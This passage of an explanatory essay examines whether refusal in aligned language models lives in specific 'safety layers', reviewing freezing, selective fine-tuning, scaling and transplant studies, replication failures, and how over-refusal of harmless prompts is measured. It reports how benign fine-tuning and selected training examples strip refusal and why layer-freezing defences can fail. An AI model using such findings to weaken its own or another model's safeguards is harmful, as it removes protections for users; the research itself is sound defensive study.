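# Freezing and selectively fine-tuning layers as tests of where refusal lives in a language model

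## What does it mean to say that refusal lives in particular layers?

A language model refuses when it declines to carry out a harmful request. Companies train their chat models to refuse, and several research groups have claimed that this behaviour depends on a small part of the network. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) claim that a short run of neighbouring layers in the middle of the model, the "safety layers", lets it tell malicious requests from normal ones. Two kinds of experiment seem to test this. One freezes the chosen layers while the rest of the model is trained further, and the other trains only the chosen layers. But "refusal lives in these layers" can mean at least five different things, and what either experiment can show depends on which one is meant.

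### Layers, training and refusal

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and Qwen2.5-14B, from Alibaba, has 48. Each layer has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Within a layer, the attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the feed-forward part, or MLP, processes each token's vector separately.

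Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total that results is called the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the passage of token $i$ through layer $l$, leaving out some details, as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

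After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token. Because every layer adds its output to the stream, the stream leaving layer 12 includes the outputs of all layers up to and including 12. This affects what one can conclude from examining or replacing the stream at that point.

Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text. It can continue text but has not been trained to refuse. They then train it on examples of instructions being followed well, and usually adjust it further toward answers people prefer. This produces an aligned model, which follows ordinary instructions and refuses harmful ones. When asked for instructions on robbing a bank, for example, the aligned version of Llama-3.1-8B outputs "I can't fulfill that request."

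Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, such as a company's customer questions. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that instead keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small correction to it, called an adapter. The adapter is the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with $W + BA$. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this cut the number of trainable values by a factor of 10,000.

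Freezing means keeping chosen weights fixed during fine-tuning. In full fine-tuning, the experimenter discards the updates for the frozen layers, while with adapters, the experimenter adds none to those layers. A frozen layer still applies its old weights, but its input may change if earlier layers are trained, and later layers may learn to use its output differently.

### The provider's problem

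Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the training data is not harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Both models became less safe.

Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusal, but the effect varies with the data and the model. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on such data to make 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. General instruction data caused most of the weakening. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusal intact, although the mathematics problems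 weakened it in one model, OLMo-2-13B. The Llama model that had declined to help with the bank robbery still declined after training on school mathematics, but it started listing steps after training on Alpaca.

Fine-tuning can also remove refusal while leaving most other abilities intact. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Safety Routing Breaks* on aligned models that answered almost no harmful requests before fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples, and up to 85.7% of them afterwards. By comparison, a model fine-tuned for science questions lost only about 10% of its accuracy on them after the same further fine-tuning.

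A provider who fine-tunes models on customers' data would like to know which weights to protect. If refusal depended on seven layers out of 32, the provider could freeze those seven and train the other 25 on the customer's data, which is essentially the defence that Li, Yao and colleagues propose. Researchers disagree, though, about how large a part of the model needs protecting. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that look for this part among single weights, neurons (rows or columns of a weight matrix) and whole layers, and inside adapters.

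### Five claims in one sentence

The sentence "safety lives in layers 6 to 12", which uses the layer range published for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, may mean any of the following.

| Name | Claim about layers 6 to 12 | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishability | Harmful and harmless requests become distinguishable there | Record the residual stream at each layer for both kinds of request and see where the two sets come apart |
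| Necessity | Removing those weights destroys refusal | Delete or zero the weights and count the refusals that remain |
| Restoration | Restoring the original state there brings refusal back | Copy the aligned model's internal state at those layers into a model that has stopped refusing, and see whether it refuses again |
| Selective change | Changing only those weights is enough to remove refusal | Fine-tune those layers alone and see whether refusal disappears |
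| Protection | Protecting those weights is enough to keep refusal | Freeze those layers, fine-tune the rest and see whether refusal survives |

No claim in the table entails the one below it, yet papers often move easily between them. The abstract of *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* goes from the first claim to the last, starting with layers that distinguish malicious requests and ending with a proposal to freeze them. Li, Su and colleagues require a safety region to be "reliable", meaning that constraining or modifying it should change how the model answers safety-related questions. They allow this to be shown by ablating (removing), rescaling or freezing the region, so a region could pass the test when ablated but fail it when frozen.

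Researchers usually test whether a model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests by training a probe, a simple classifier, on its internal states. Cao and colleagues trained probes on each aligned model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). At the last token of the request, AUROC was at least 0.9987 in all 138 models, so the probes could still separate harmful from harmless requests even in a model that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones.

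Some of that near-perfect score may come from vocabulary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found that word counts alone reach 0.992 on a similar pairing of public harmful and harmless prompts, so they drew both kinds from a single source, where word counts reach only about 0.84. On this harder comparison, probes scored 0.946 to 0.976 in aligned models and 0.907 to 0.944 in their base models, so most of the distinction was in place before anyone trained the models to refuse. This makes it hard to accept the reasoning in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025), which treats a widening gap between normal and malicious requests in the middle layers as direct evidence of safety layers. The gap shows only that the states differ. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is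 Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as their worked example of this error, arguing that being able to decode refusal from a layer does not justify saying that the layer computes it.

Suppose that refusal needs both a part in layer 8 that detects harm and a part in layer 25 that turns this detection into a refusal. Deleting layer 8 destroys refusal, but if fine-tuning has damaged layer 25, restoring the state at layer 8 does not bring refusal back. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to copying internal states between runs, call this arrangement an AND circuit and warn that tests of what is necessary and tests of what is sufficient are not symmetric. Deletion results are also hard to interpret because a layer does many jobs, so a model without it may stop refusing because its output has become incoherent.

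Suppose either of two parts can produce refusal alone. In a model where both are broken, restoring one brings refusal back, but in a healthy model, breaking that one changes nothing because the other takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite real cases of such backup components, which in one study compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. The residual stream also makes restoration harder to interpret. Restoring the full state at layer 12 gives the damaged model everything the original had computed up to that point, so recovery doesn't show that layer 12's own weights play a special role.

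In earlier work on factual knowledge, *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that knowing the layer where restoration locates a fact does not help in choosing which layer to edit to replace that fact.

The last step, from selective change to protection, is the one a provider cares about, and it fails. Let $\theta$ be the aligned model's weights, $S$ the chosen layers and $R$ the refusal rate. Selective change means that $R(\theta + \Delta)$ is low for some update $\Delta$ that is zero everywhere outside $S$. Protection means that $R(\theta + \Delta)$ stays high for every update $\Delta$ that is zero inside $S$ and that the fine-tuning in question could produce. One example is enough to establish selective change, but protection requires ruling out all the other routes by which training might remove refusal, and finding one route doesn't show how many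 others there are.

There may be many places in a model where an edit can produce the same behavior. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness, not refusal, in a 7-billion-weight model with 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention parts of the layers). A standard method had identified 16 heads as the location of truthful answering. The best possible edit to those 16 worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. This is not strong evidence for that location, because the best edits to 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well. They then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone was enough. Refusal may differ from truthfulness in this respect, but a successful local edit cannot by itself show that it does.

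### Scoring refusal and harm

All of these tests except distinguishability rely on counting refusals, which researchers do in several ways. The oldest method is to search the answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This is easy to run and repeat, but it misses refusals in unusual words and does not distinguish harmful answers from gibberish. Lee and colleagues therefore require both a refusal phrase near the beginning of the answer and low perplexity, which means that the original model assigns the text a high probability.

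Another approach is to score the harm directly. Arditi and colleagues passed each answer to Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to label text safe or unsafe, and reported the results separately from the phrase count. Others use a general-purpose language model as a judge. Cao and colleagues' judges sorted answers into refusals, deflections (a lecture or a safe alternative instead of the requested help), compliance and incoherent text.

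Judges also make mistakes. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. It tested whether nearly 20 scoring methods ranked harmful answers above harmless ones, and the best existing method scored 0.823 on a scale from 0 to 1. Language-model judges tended to overrate answers that accept the request but then deliver nothing.

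"Not refused" and "harmful" are thus different outcomes. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 answers to harmful requests in two ways, by checking for refusal phrases and with a newer version of Llama Guard. The two scores disagreed on 9,653 answers. Of these, 8,917 contained no refusal phrase but were rated safe by Llama Guard. One model, asked for a program to steal a company's data, repeated the request and added that it "is highly illegal and unethical". Asked to teach cyberbullying, it replied that it is best to be kind. A phrase count records both as lost refusals, although neither answer helps an attacker. The other 736 answers contained a refusal phrase but were unsafe, which can happen when a model apologises and then helps.

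Studies define "attack success rate" differently. It is always a share of harmful test requests, but Guo and colleagues count an answer as a success when a judge rates it unsafe, while a study that relies on phrases counts every answer that doesn't contain a refusal. How often a model refuses before fine-tuning also matters. Lee and colleagues left out one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, because it refused only 16 to 18% of harmful requests to begin with, so fine-tuning could not reduce its refusals by much.

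Finally, a model can score perfectly on harmful requests by refusing everything, so researchers also test it on harmless ones. This second test detects over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests, especially those that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. When Arditi and colleagues added a single vector to a model's residual stream, the model declined to list the benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The intact models in Lee and colleagues' study refused about 4 to 6% of harmless prompts. One attempt to repair a damaged model brought refusal of harmful requests back to 98%, but the repaired model also refused 66% of harmless ones.

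## How were the safety layers found, and can the finding be repeated?

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) first described a two-stage method for finding these layers in *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models*. The final version of the paper, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, keeps both stages. Stage one compares vectors inside the model to find a rough range of layers. Stage two changes the weights in that range and counts refusals to find where the range starts and ends. Another group has since reproduced stage one but could not reproduce stage two. Similar methods point to different layers.

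### Stage one: comparing vectors layer by layer

Li, Yao and colleagues studied four aligned models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7b-chat from Meta, gemma-2b-it from Google and Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct from Microsoft. They gave each model 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in its usual prompt template and recorded the vector at the last token after every layer. The template ends every prompt with the same token, so this vector starts out identical for every question and can differ only because attention brings in information from earlier tokens.

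To compare two vectors $u$ and $v$, they used the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At each layer they drew random pairs of harmless questions, and random pairs made of one harmless and one harmful question. The gap at layer $l$ is the difference between the two average angles:

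$$g(l) = \bar\theta_{\text{harmless, harmful}}(l) - \bar\theta_{\text{harmless, harmless}}(l).$$

The gap is close to zero in the first few layers, widens quickly over a stretch of layers, and then levels off. Li, Yao and colleagues took the stretch where it widens as their first estimate of the safety layers. They suggest that the early layers do a preliminary reading of the sentence, the middle ones detect malicious intent, and the later ones analyse the meaning.

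These pairs do not separate harm from subject matter, because harmful questions tend to be about weapons, drugs or fraud and harmless ones about other things. A gap might also open between harmless questions about cooking and harmless ones about tax. The gap's position is also hard to interpret, because a gap that becomes visible at layer 8 may have built up from small contributions by several earlier layers.

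### Stage two: scaling the weights

The second stage measures over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless questions. An aligned model already refuses nearly every plainly harmful request, so strengthening its safety mechanism could hardly raise the number of those refusals, but the number of harmless questions it refuses can rise or fall. Li, Yao and colleagues assembled 731 harmless questions and assumed that multiplying the weights of the safety layers by a constant $\alpha$ would strengthen refusal if $\alpha$ is above 1 and weaken it if $\alpha$ is below 1.

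The search starts from the range of layers found in stage one. The experimenter multiplies all the weights in that range by $\alpha$, counts the refusals, then extends the range by one layer and counts again. With $\alpha$ above 1, the new layer is a safety layer if the count rises but not if it falls, because scaling up an unrelated layer is supposed to dilute the effect of the safety-related weights. The upper edge is therefore where the count peaks. For Phi-3-mini, $\alpha$ was 0.8, so the upper edge is where the count is lowest. The experimenter can adjust the lower edge in the same way.

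The resulting ranges are layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 6 to 11 in gemma-2b-it and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini. The paper places them all in the middle of the network, but their relative depths are quite different. The range runs from about 19% to 38% of the way through Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 32 layers, and from about 33% to 61% of the way through gemma-2b-it's 18.

Much of the argument depends on the assumption about dilution, but a peak could have another explanation. Scaling more layers disturbs everything the model does, and a badly disturbed model may stop refusing because it no longer answers coherently. The count would then peak where general damage overtakes the effect on refusal, and the layer at the peak need not have any special connection with safety.

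### What happened when others repeated the two stages

In February 2026, Li, Su and colleagues reran the method on the same four models, using the code Li, Yao and colleagues had released. For stage one, they kept the 100 harmless questions and replaced the harmful ones with each of nine new sets in turn. Each time, the curves went through the same three phases at nearly the same layers as before.

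This confirms that the gap does not depend on the original study's harmful questions. But the ten sets are not independent tests, because all nine new ones come from one public collection, PKU-SafeRLHF, and the harmless questions never changed. The gap could therefore still reflect a difference in subject matter.

Stage two did not replicate. The released code lacked the part that decides whether an answer is a refusal, so Li, Su and colleagues built two replacements, a search for refusal phrases and a GPT-4 judge. They checked both against one author's labels on 100 questions per model, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was between 0.88 and 0.98 for the judge and between 0.70 and 0.93 for the phrase search. Errors in identifying refusals are therefore unlikely to explain the failure to replicate.

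Neither scorer reproduced the number of questions that the unmodified Llama 2 model had refused in the original study. For Llama 3, the counts during the search for the upper edge differed in size from the published ones. For Phi-3-mini, the lowest count seemed to come at the last layer of the network, not at layer 15.

They then drew two new sets of 731 questions, balanced across ten categories, from OR-Bench, a collection of 80,000 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. They kept the lower edge from stage one and searched again for the upper edge. On the new questions, the Llama 2 curve had several peaks. Across the datasets, the peaks fell at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 for Llama 2, and at 13, 16 and 28 for Llama 3. The curve for gemma-2b-it was too smooth to give an edge even on the original questions, and Phi-3-mini showed no clear minimum on the new ones.

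The mismatch in refusal counts may simply reflect something like an undocumented difference in prompts or settings. That would not explain why the peaks moved, because Li, Su and colleagues changed only the questions between their own runs. A peak at layer 29 would put the safety layers of Llama 2 at 6 to 29, three quarters of the network. The published range of 6 to 14 therefore depends on the questions used to find it. This leaves open whether the middle layers matter for refusal, but a provider who wants to know exactly which layers to protect cannot get a stable answer from this method.

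### Do different datasets pick out the same weights?

Li, Su and colleagues also propose two criteria for a safety region besides reliability, the requirement that changes to the region affect safety-related answers. Locality means that those changes should not affect the model's other abilities. Convergent identifiability means that different sets of harmful questions should lead to the same region, since a real feature of the model should not depend on the sample used to find it. Earlier studies had tested reliability and locality to some extent, but not convergent identifiability.

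To measure it, they ran each method on ten datasets and compared the ten regions using intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}(S_0,\dots,S_9) = \frac{|S_0 \cap S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_9|}{|S_0 \cup S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_9|}.$$

The IoU is the number of parts that appear in every region divided by the number that appear in at least one, so identical regions score 1. If one dataset gave layers 6 to 12 and another gave layers 6 to 14, the two regions would share seven of nine layers, for an IoU of 0.78.

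Since stage two gave no usable layer ranges, the comparison covers only methods that select smaller parts of the model. SNIP scores each weight by how much it affects the model's error on refusal answers, and Wanda by how much it affects the output. SafeNeuron selects neurons that are consistently active on harmful questions, and NLSR selects important weights inside adapters. The researchers also applied each method to harmless instructions to find the weights that matter for ordinary usefulness. They then removed these weights from the safety regions and compared the regions again.

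| Method | What it selects | IoU of ten regions | IoU after removing utility weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Adapter weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Li, Su and colleagues describe this overlap as low to moderate, which is fair relative to the maximum of 1, but it is far above chance. If ten datasets each picked 1% of the weights at random, the probability that a given weight appeared in all ten would be $10^{-20}$. With SNIP and the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the IoU was 0.29. So the methods find something stable, but much of it seems to be weights that the model needs for any task. Removing the top 2% of utility weights cut the SNIP overlap from 0.29 to 0.18, and SafeNeuron lost about two thirds or more of its overlap in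 every model.

Some of the stability also comes from using similar data. For SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researchers measured how the overlap shrank as they added ten datasets one at a time. Nine came from the same collection, and the other was the original study's dataset. When the last dataset added was from the collection, the overlap (without utility weights) fell by only 3.3%, which made the region look stable. When they added the original study's dataset last, the overlap fell by 23.7%. This is a reason for caution about the successful replication of stage one, because its nine new datasets also came from one collection.

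Follow-up tests used datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as cybercrime or human trafficking. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar content gave more similar regions, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28, so content similarity explains less of the variation in its regions.

Li, Su and colleagues offer several explanations. Safety may depend on different parts of the model for different requests, or the region may be real but have no sharp boundary. Other parts may also take over when someone constrains the ones that a method has found. They present their results as a test of whether the methods are consistent, and do not deny that some methods work in particular settings. IoU measures how much two regions share the same weights, not whether they do the same job, so two regions with little overlap might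 both be worth protecting. But low overlap is a reason not to speak of a single place where safety is stored.

### Other methods find other layers

A method called LARF uses scaling to find a single layer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, designed it to find harmless-looking training examples that weaken refusal, and they needed a layer at which to inspect the examples. They took 110 harmless instructions that contain dangerous-looking verbs and scaled the weights of one layer at a time up and down by 10% and 20%. If $c_l^{+}$ and $c_l^{-}$ are the numbers of refusals after scaling layer $l$ up and down by a fraction $\alpha$, the layer's sensitivity is

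$$k_l = \max_{\alpha \in \{0.1,\,0.2\}} \frac{c_l^{+}(\alpha) - c_l^{-}(\alpha)}{\alpha}.$$

The most sensitive layer was 13 in both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 18 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 25 in Qwen2, 16 in Mistral-v0.2 and 21 in Phi-3-mini. The effect was large in Llama 3, where $k$ was 370, equivalent to a change of 37 refusals out of 110 at 10% scaling, or 74 at 20%. It was smaller in Mistral, where $k$ was 140.

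Scaling one layer at a time avoids dilution, and the small factors limit general damage. Li, Li and colleagues report that many layers behaved erratically when scaled by more than 20%, which they attribute to the model becoming confused. This adds to the doubts about stage two of the original method, which scaled several layers at once and, for Phi-3-mini, reduced their weights by 20%.

However, LARF searched only from layer 11 upwards, citing the original safety-layers paper for the claim that earlier layers lack safety awareness. In Llama 3, this excluded layers 6 to 10, which are most of the published range. LARF chose layer 13, just above that range, but might have chosen a lower layer if the search had included them. The Phi-3-mini result is more informative because the published range, layers 11 to 15, was entirely within the search, and LARF still chose layer 21.

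| Model | Original range | Upper edges found on replication | Most sensitive layer in LARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 13, 16, 28 | 13 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 16, 20, 24, 29 | Not tested |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | No precise edge | Not tested |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | No clear minimum on new questions | 21 |

To test whether their chosen layer served its intended purpose, Li, Li and colleagues ranked the examples in Alpaca at each layer from 11 to 31 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They ranked each example by whether its vector looked more like a harmful request being answered or one being refused. They then fine-tuned the model on the 1,000 examples ranked most dangerous at each layer. Fine-tuning on the examples selected at layer 13 did the most damage to the model's safety on all three sets of harmful test requests.

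On one benchmark, HarmBench, the attack success rate was 9.5% before fine-tuning, 15% after training on 1,000 random examples and 35.5% after training on the 1,000 that LARF flagged. It was zero after training on the 1,000 that LARF ranked as safest. LARF had smaller effects when used to filter realistic training data. When 2,000 of 10,000 programming examples were removed at random, 14.5% of Llama 3.1's answers were maximally harmful, compared with 10.25% when the 2,000 most suspect examples were removed. There was no difference on mathematics data.

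Layer 13 is a good place to read which training examples will weaken refusal, and this finding doesn't depend on the over-refusal count used to choose the layer. But it doesn't show that the weights of layer 13 produce refusal. Information from earlier layers may just be easiest to read there.

In *Localizing Safety Alignment* (August 2026), Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari copied selected weights from safety-trained models into counterparts without that training, instead of scaling weights. They used two pairs of models, one based on Qwen with 28 layers and one based on Llama-3.1-8B with 32, and counted how many harmful requests each hybrid refused. They tested only requests that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered, so the count measures how much of the missing refusal the copied weights supplied.

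Copying the MLPs transferred refusal much better than copying the attention parts. On the Qwen-based pair, the hybrid with all the MLPs refused 61 of 100 harmful requests, and the hybrid with all the attention parts refused 8. The MLP hybrid also acquired over-refusal, rejecting 33 of 100 harmless requests.

This comparison doesn't control for the number of weights copied. MLPs hold about four times as many weights as attention parts in Llama-3.1-8B and about seven times as many in the Qwen-based model, so some of the difference may come from copying more of the safety-trained model.

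Zong and colleagues then divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and, at each step, added the block that most increased refusal. They ran this search on three sets of 30 harmful requests for each pair. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, which they take as evidence that refusal is concentrated there. This range agrees fairly well with the published ranges for the two Llama models.

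The margins are thin, though. In four of the six searches, layers 8 to 11 beat the next-best block by a single refusal. In the other two, they tied with other blocks and won on a tie-break that counted safe answers other than refusals. In one of these ties, no single block in the Llama pair produced any refusals on that set. In the test with 100 requests, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals, layers 20 to 23 produced 11 and layers 4 to 7 produced 8. Winning all six searches is some evidence for the middle block, but it shows a slight advantage rather than a concentration of refusal in one place.

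Zong and colleagues also tried larger transplants, copying whole layers, both attention and MLP. In the Qwen-based model, copying the first half, which includes layers 8 to 11, produced 24 refusals out of 100, while copying the second half produced 44.

A block's effect on refusal also depends on which other blocks are already present. On one set of 30 requests, six blocks gave 24 refusals, and adding the seventh reduced this to 19. In five of the six searches, adding at least one of the blocks lowered the number of refusals. Ranking the blocks one by one therefore cannot show how much of refusal each one holds.

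*SABER* (Joshi, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2025), a paper on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal), adds another location, placing safety mechanisms mainly in the middle-to-late layers.

Some of these disagreements may be only apparent, because the methods measure different things. An early layer could be the first to represent harmful and harmless requests differently, while scaling a late layer could affect the final answer most, and both layers could take part in refusal. But the two scaling methods disagree about Phi-3-mini even though both count refusals of harmless questions.

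### Do base models already tell harmful requests apart?

One argument for the safety layers is that they seem to come from safety training. Li, Yao and colleagues repeated stage one on the base models of Llama 3, Llama 2 and gemma, and found no gap between the two curves. They could not test Phi-3-mini's base model because Microsoft had not released it. They conclude that alignment creates the safety layers. The result also partly resolves the worry that different topics alone could open the gap, since the gap should then appear in the base models too.

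Lee and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since their probes separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in base models as in aligned ones. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-2-13B with 200 prompts of each kind. They gave the base and aligned versions of each model exactly the same tokens, including the chat template, so only the weights differed.

Probes on the aligned model scored higher than probes on its base model at every depth tested, but only by 0.026 to 0.043 AUROC. The base-model scores were all at least 0.061 above the best score from word counts alone on these prompts, so the probes were using more than vocabulary.

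These findings can both be right. The angle between two vectors depends on all of their entries, whereas a probe can pick out one direction and ignore the rest. Suppose that harmful requests differ from harmless ones only by a shift of size $d$ along one direction, at right angles to the average vector. Let $\sigma$ be the ordinary variation between requests along that direction and $L$ the typical length of a vector. If the variation follows a bell curve, then a probe that reads this direction scores

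$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, while the average cosine for mixed pairs is smaller than for harmless pairs by a factor of roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + d^2/L^2}}.$$

A shift of $d = 2.25\,\sigma$ gives an AUROC of 0.94, about the best result from the base models. Vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries. If each entry varies by $\sigma$, then $L$ is at least $64\,\sigma$, and the shift lowers the average cosine by less than 0.1%. The two curves would look identical even though a probe could separate the requests well. Real vectors are less regular, but the example shows why the lack of a gap between the curves is poor evidence that a model cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

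On this reading, a base model already represents the difference between malicious and normal requests, and alignment makes that difference a much larger part of the vector from which the model starts its answer. The gap in stage one would then show where an aligned model amplifies the difference. This amplification might still matter a great deal for refusal, but *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* makes a stronger claim, that these layers are crucial for distinguishing malicious requests in the first place.

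The comparison is limited because the two studies used different prompts and had no pair of models in common. Lee and colleagues also tested only four depths in each model, the shallowest of them layer 9 in Llama-3.1-8B, so their results don't show where in a base model the difference first appears. The aligned Llama model had its largest advantage over the base model at layer 9, 0.958 against 0.915, which is compatible with alignment having a special effect in that region. Measuring the angles and probe scores at every layer of the same aligned and base models, with the same prompts, would show whether the gap in angles opens where the probe improves.

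## What would a freezing or selective-training experiment have to show?

Because the methods for finding the safety layers disagree, a provider might test a range of layers by freezing it, fine-tuning the rest of the model and counting refusals. A researcher might instead train only that range and see whether refusal disappears. Both tests are easy to run but hard to interpret, because refusal can survive or disappear for reasons unrelated to where it is located.

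Freezing some layers of a model is the same as selectively training the rest. In a 32-layer model, for example, freezing layers 6 to 12 means training only layers 0 to 5 and 13 to 31. So if training layers 0 to 3 alone can remove refusal, freezing any of the other layers cannot protect the model from someone who trains only those four.

### What each outcome supports

| Outcome | What it shows | What it leaves open |
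|---|---|---|
| Freezing works: refusal survives | Protection holds for this data and this training | Freezing other layers might have worked as well, because fewer weights could change or the update was weaker. The data might also have been too mild to remove refusal |
| Freezing fails: refusal disappears | Protection is false for this kind of training | The layers may still be necessary for refusal in the original model. Training may have built a new route around an intact mechanism, or the frozen range may have missed part of the mechanism |
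| Training only the chosen layers removes refusal | Selective change is true | Training other layers might remove refusal too, and the new weights may override the mechanism without damaging it |
| Training only the chosen layers leaves refusal intact | This particular run did not remove refusal | The run may have had too few trainable weights, too weak an update or too mild a dataset |

A freezing or selective-training experiment is conclusive only when refusal disappears. If refusal survives, the training may just have been too weak to remove it. This is a problem for anyone testing a defence, because they hope refusal will survive.

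Freezing and selective training show what further training does to a model. They do not directly test distinguishability, necessity or restoration, because those claims concern an aligned or damaged model before any further training.

### A model with four layers

Suppose each of a model's four layers adds a number to a refusal score, and the model refuses if the total is 3 or more. The layers add 0, 5, 0 and 0. Only layer 2 contributes to the score, and removing it brings the total down to 0, so layer 2 is necessary for refusal.

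Suppose we now freeze layer 2 and fine-tune the other layers. If layer 4 learns to add −4, the score is 5 − 4 = 1 and the model stops refusing. The freeze has failed to preserve refusal, even though the claim about layer 2 was true and layer 2 still adds 5.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose each layer adds 1.25, again for a total of 5, and fine-tuning can lower each trainable layer's contribution by at most 1. With nothing frozen, the score falls to 1. With any three layers frozen, it falls only to 4 and the model still refuses. An experimenter who froze layers 1 to 3 and compared the result only with the unfrozen model might conclude that refusal is located in those layers, when it is spread evenly across all four.

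A matched freeze, a control that freezes the same number of layers elsewhere in the network, would reveal the mistake. Freezing layers 2 to 4 also leaves a score of 4, so the choice of layers made no difference.

If fine-tuning can lower each of $m$ trainable layers by at most $\delta$, refusal survives in this evenly spread model when

$$5 - m\delta \ge 3, \quad\text{that is,}\quad m\delta \le 2.$$

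Only the number of trainable layers matters, not which ones they are. The freeze fails once $\delta$ exceeds 2, because a single trainable layer is then enough to remove refusal. Training on more harmful examples would plausibly allow a larger $\delta$, so a freeze that preserves refusal with five examples could fail with a hundred.

Even a matched freeze can fail to show that a layer is special. In the model where layer 2 produces the whole score, freezing layer 1 instead of layer 2 also fails, because layer 4 can still learn −4. Freezing layer 2 does better than the control only if training has trouble learning a contribution that offsets layer 2's. Suppose that fine-tuning can reduce an existing contribution to zero but cannot make it negative. Then freezing layer 2 keeps the score at 5, while freezing any other layer lets it fall to 0.

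If freezing the chosen layers preserves more refusal than the matched control does, those layers matter for how this training removes refusal. If both preserve equally little, freezing the chosen layers protects refusal no better than freezing others, but those layers may still produce it.

### New routes and weaker updates

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, report what may be a real case in which a mechanism is necessary for refusal but freezing it does not protect refusal. They scored the weights of two Llama 2 chat models by their importance for refusing harmful requests, then excluded those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. Removing the remaining weights, about 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90% while mostly preserving performance on six ordinary tasks.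 Yet freezing these weights protected refusal only against minor fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

That guess is reasonable, but a failed freeze cannot confirm it. Their selection deliberately excludes weights that matter for both refusing and following ordinary instructions, so those weights could still change. Fine-tuning may have damaged the original mechanism through them without creating a new route. Telling these explanations apart would require looking inside the model after the freeze has failed to check whether the original mechanism still works.

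Keeping the update small does not guarantee that refusal will survive, so it is not safe to assume that a freeze works by weakening the update. *Safety Anchor* (2026) examines defences that limit the distance between the fine-tuned weights and the aligned ones. Harmful fine-tuning, meaning training on examples of harmful requests being answered, still removed safety, because training reached other combinations of weights within the limit. Experimenters who want to rule out the size of the update as an explanation need to measure it in both the frozen model and its matched control.

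### The precedent from editing facts

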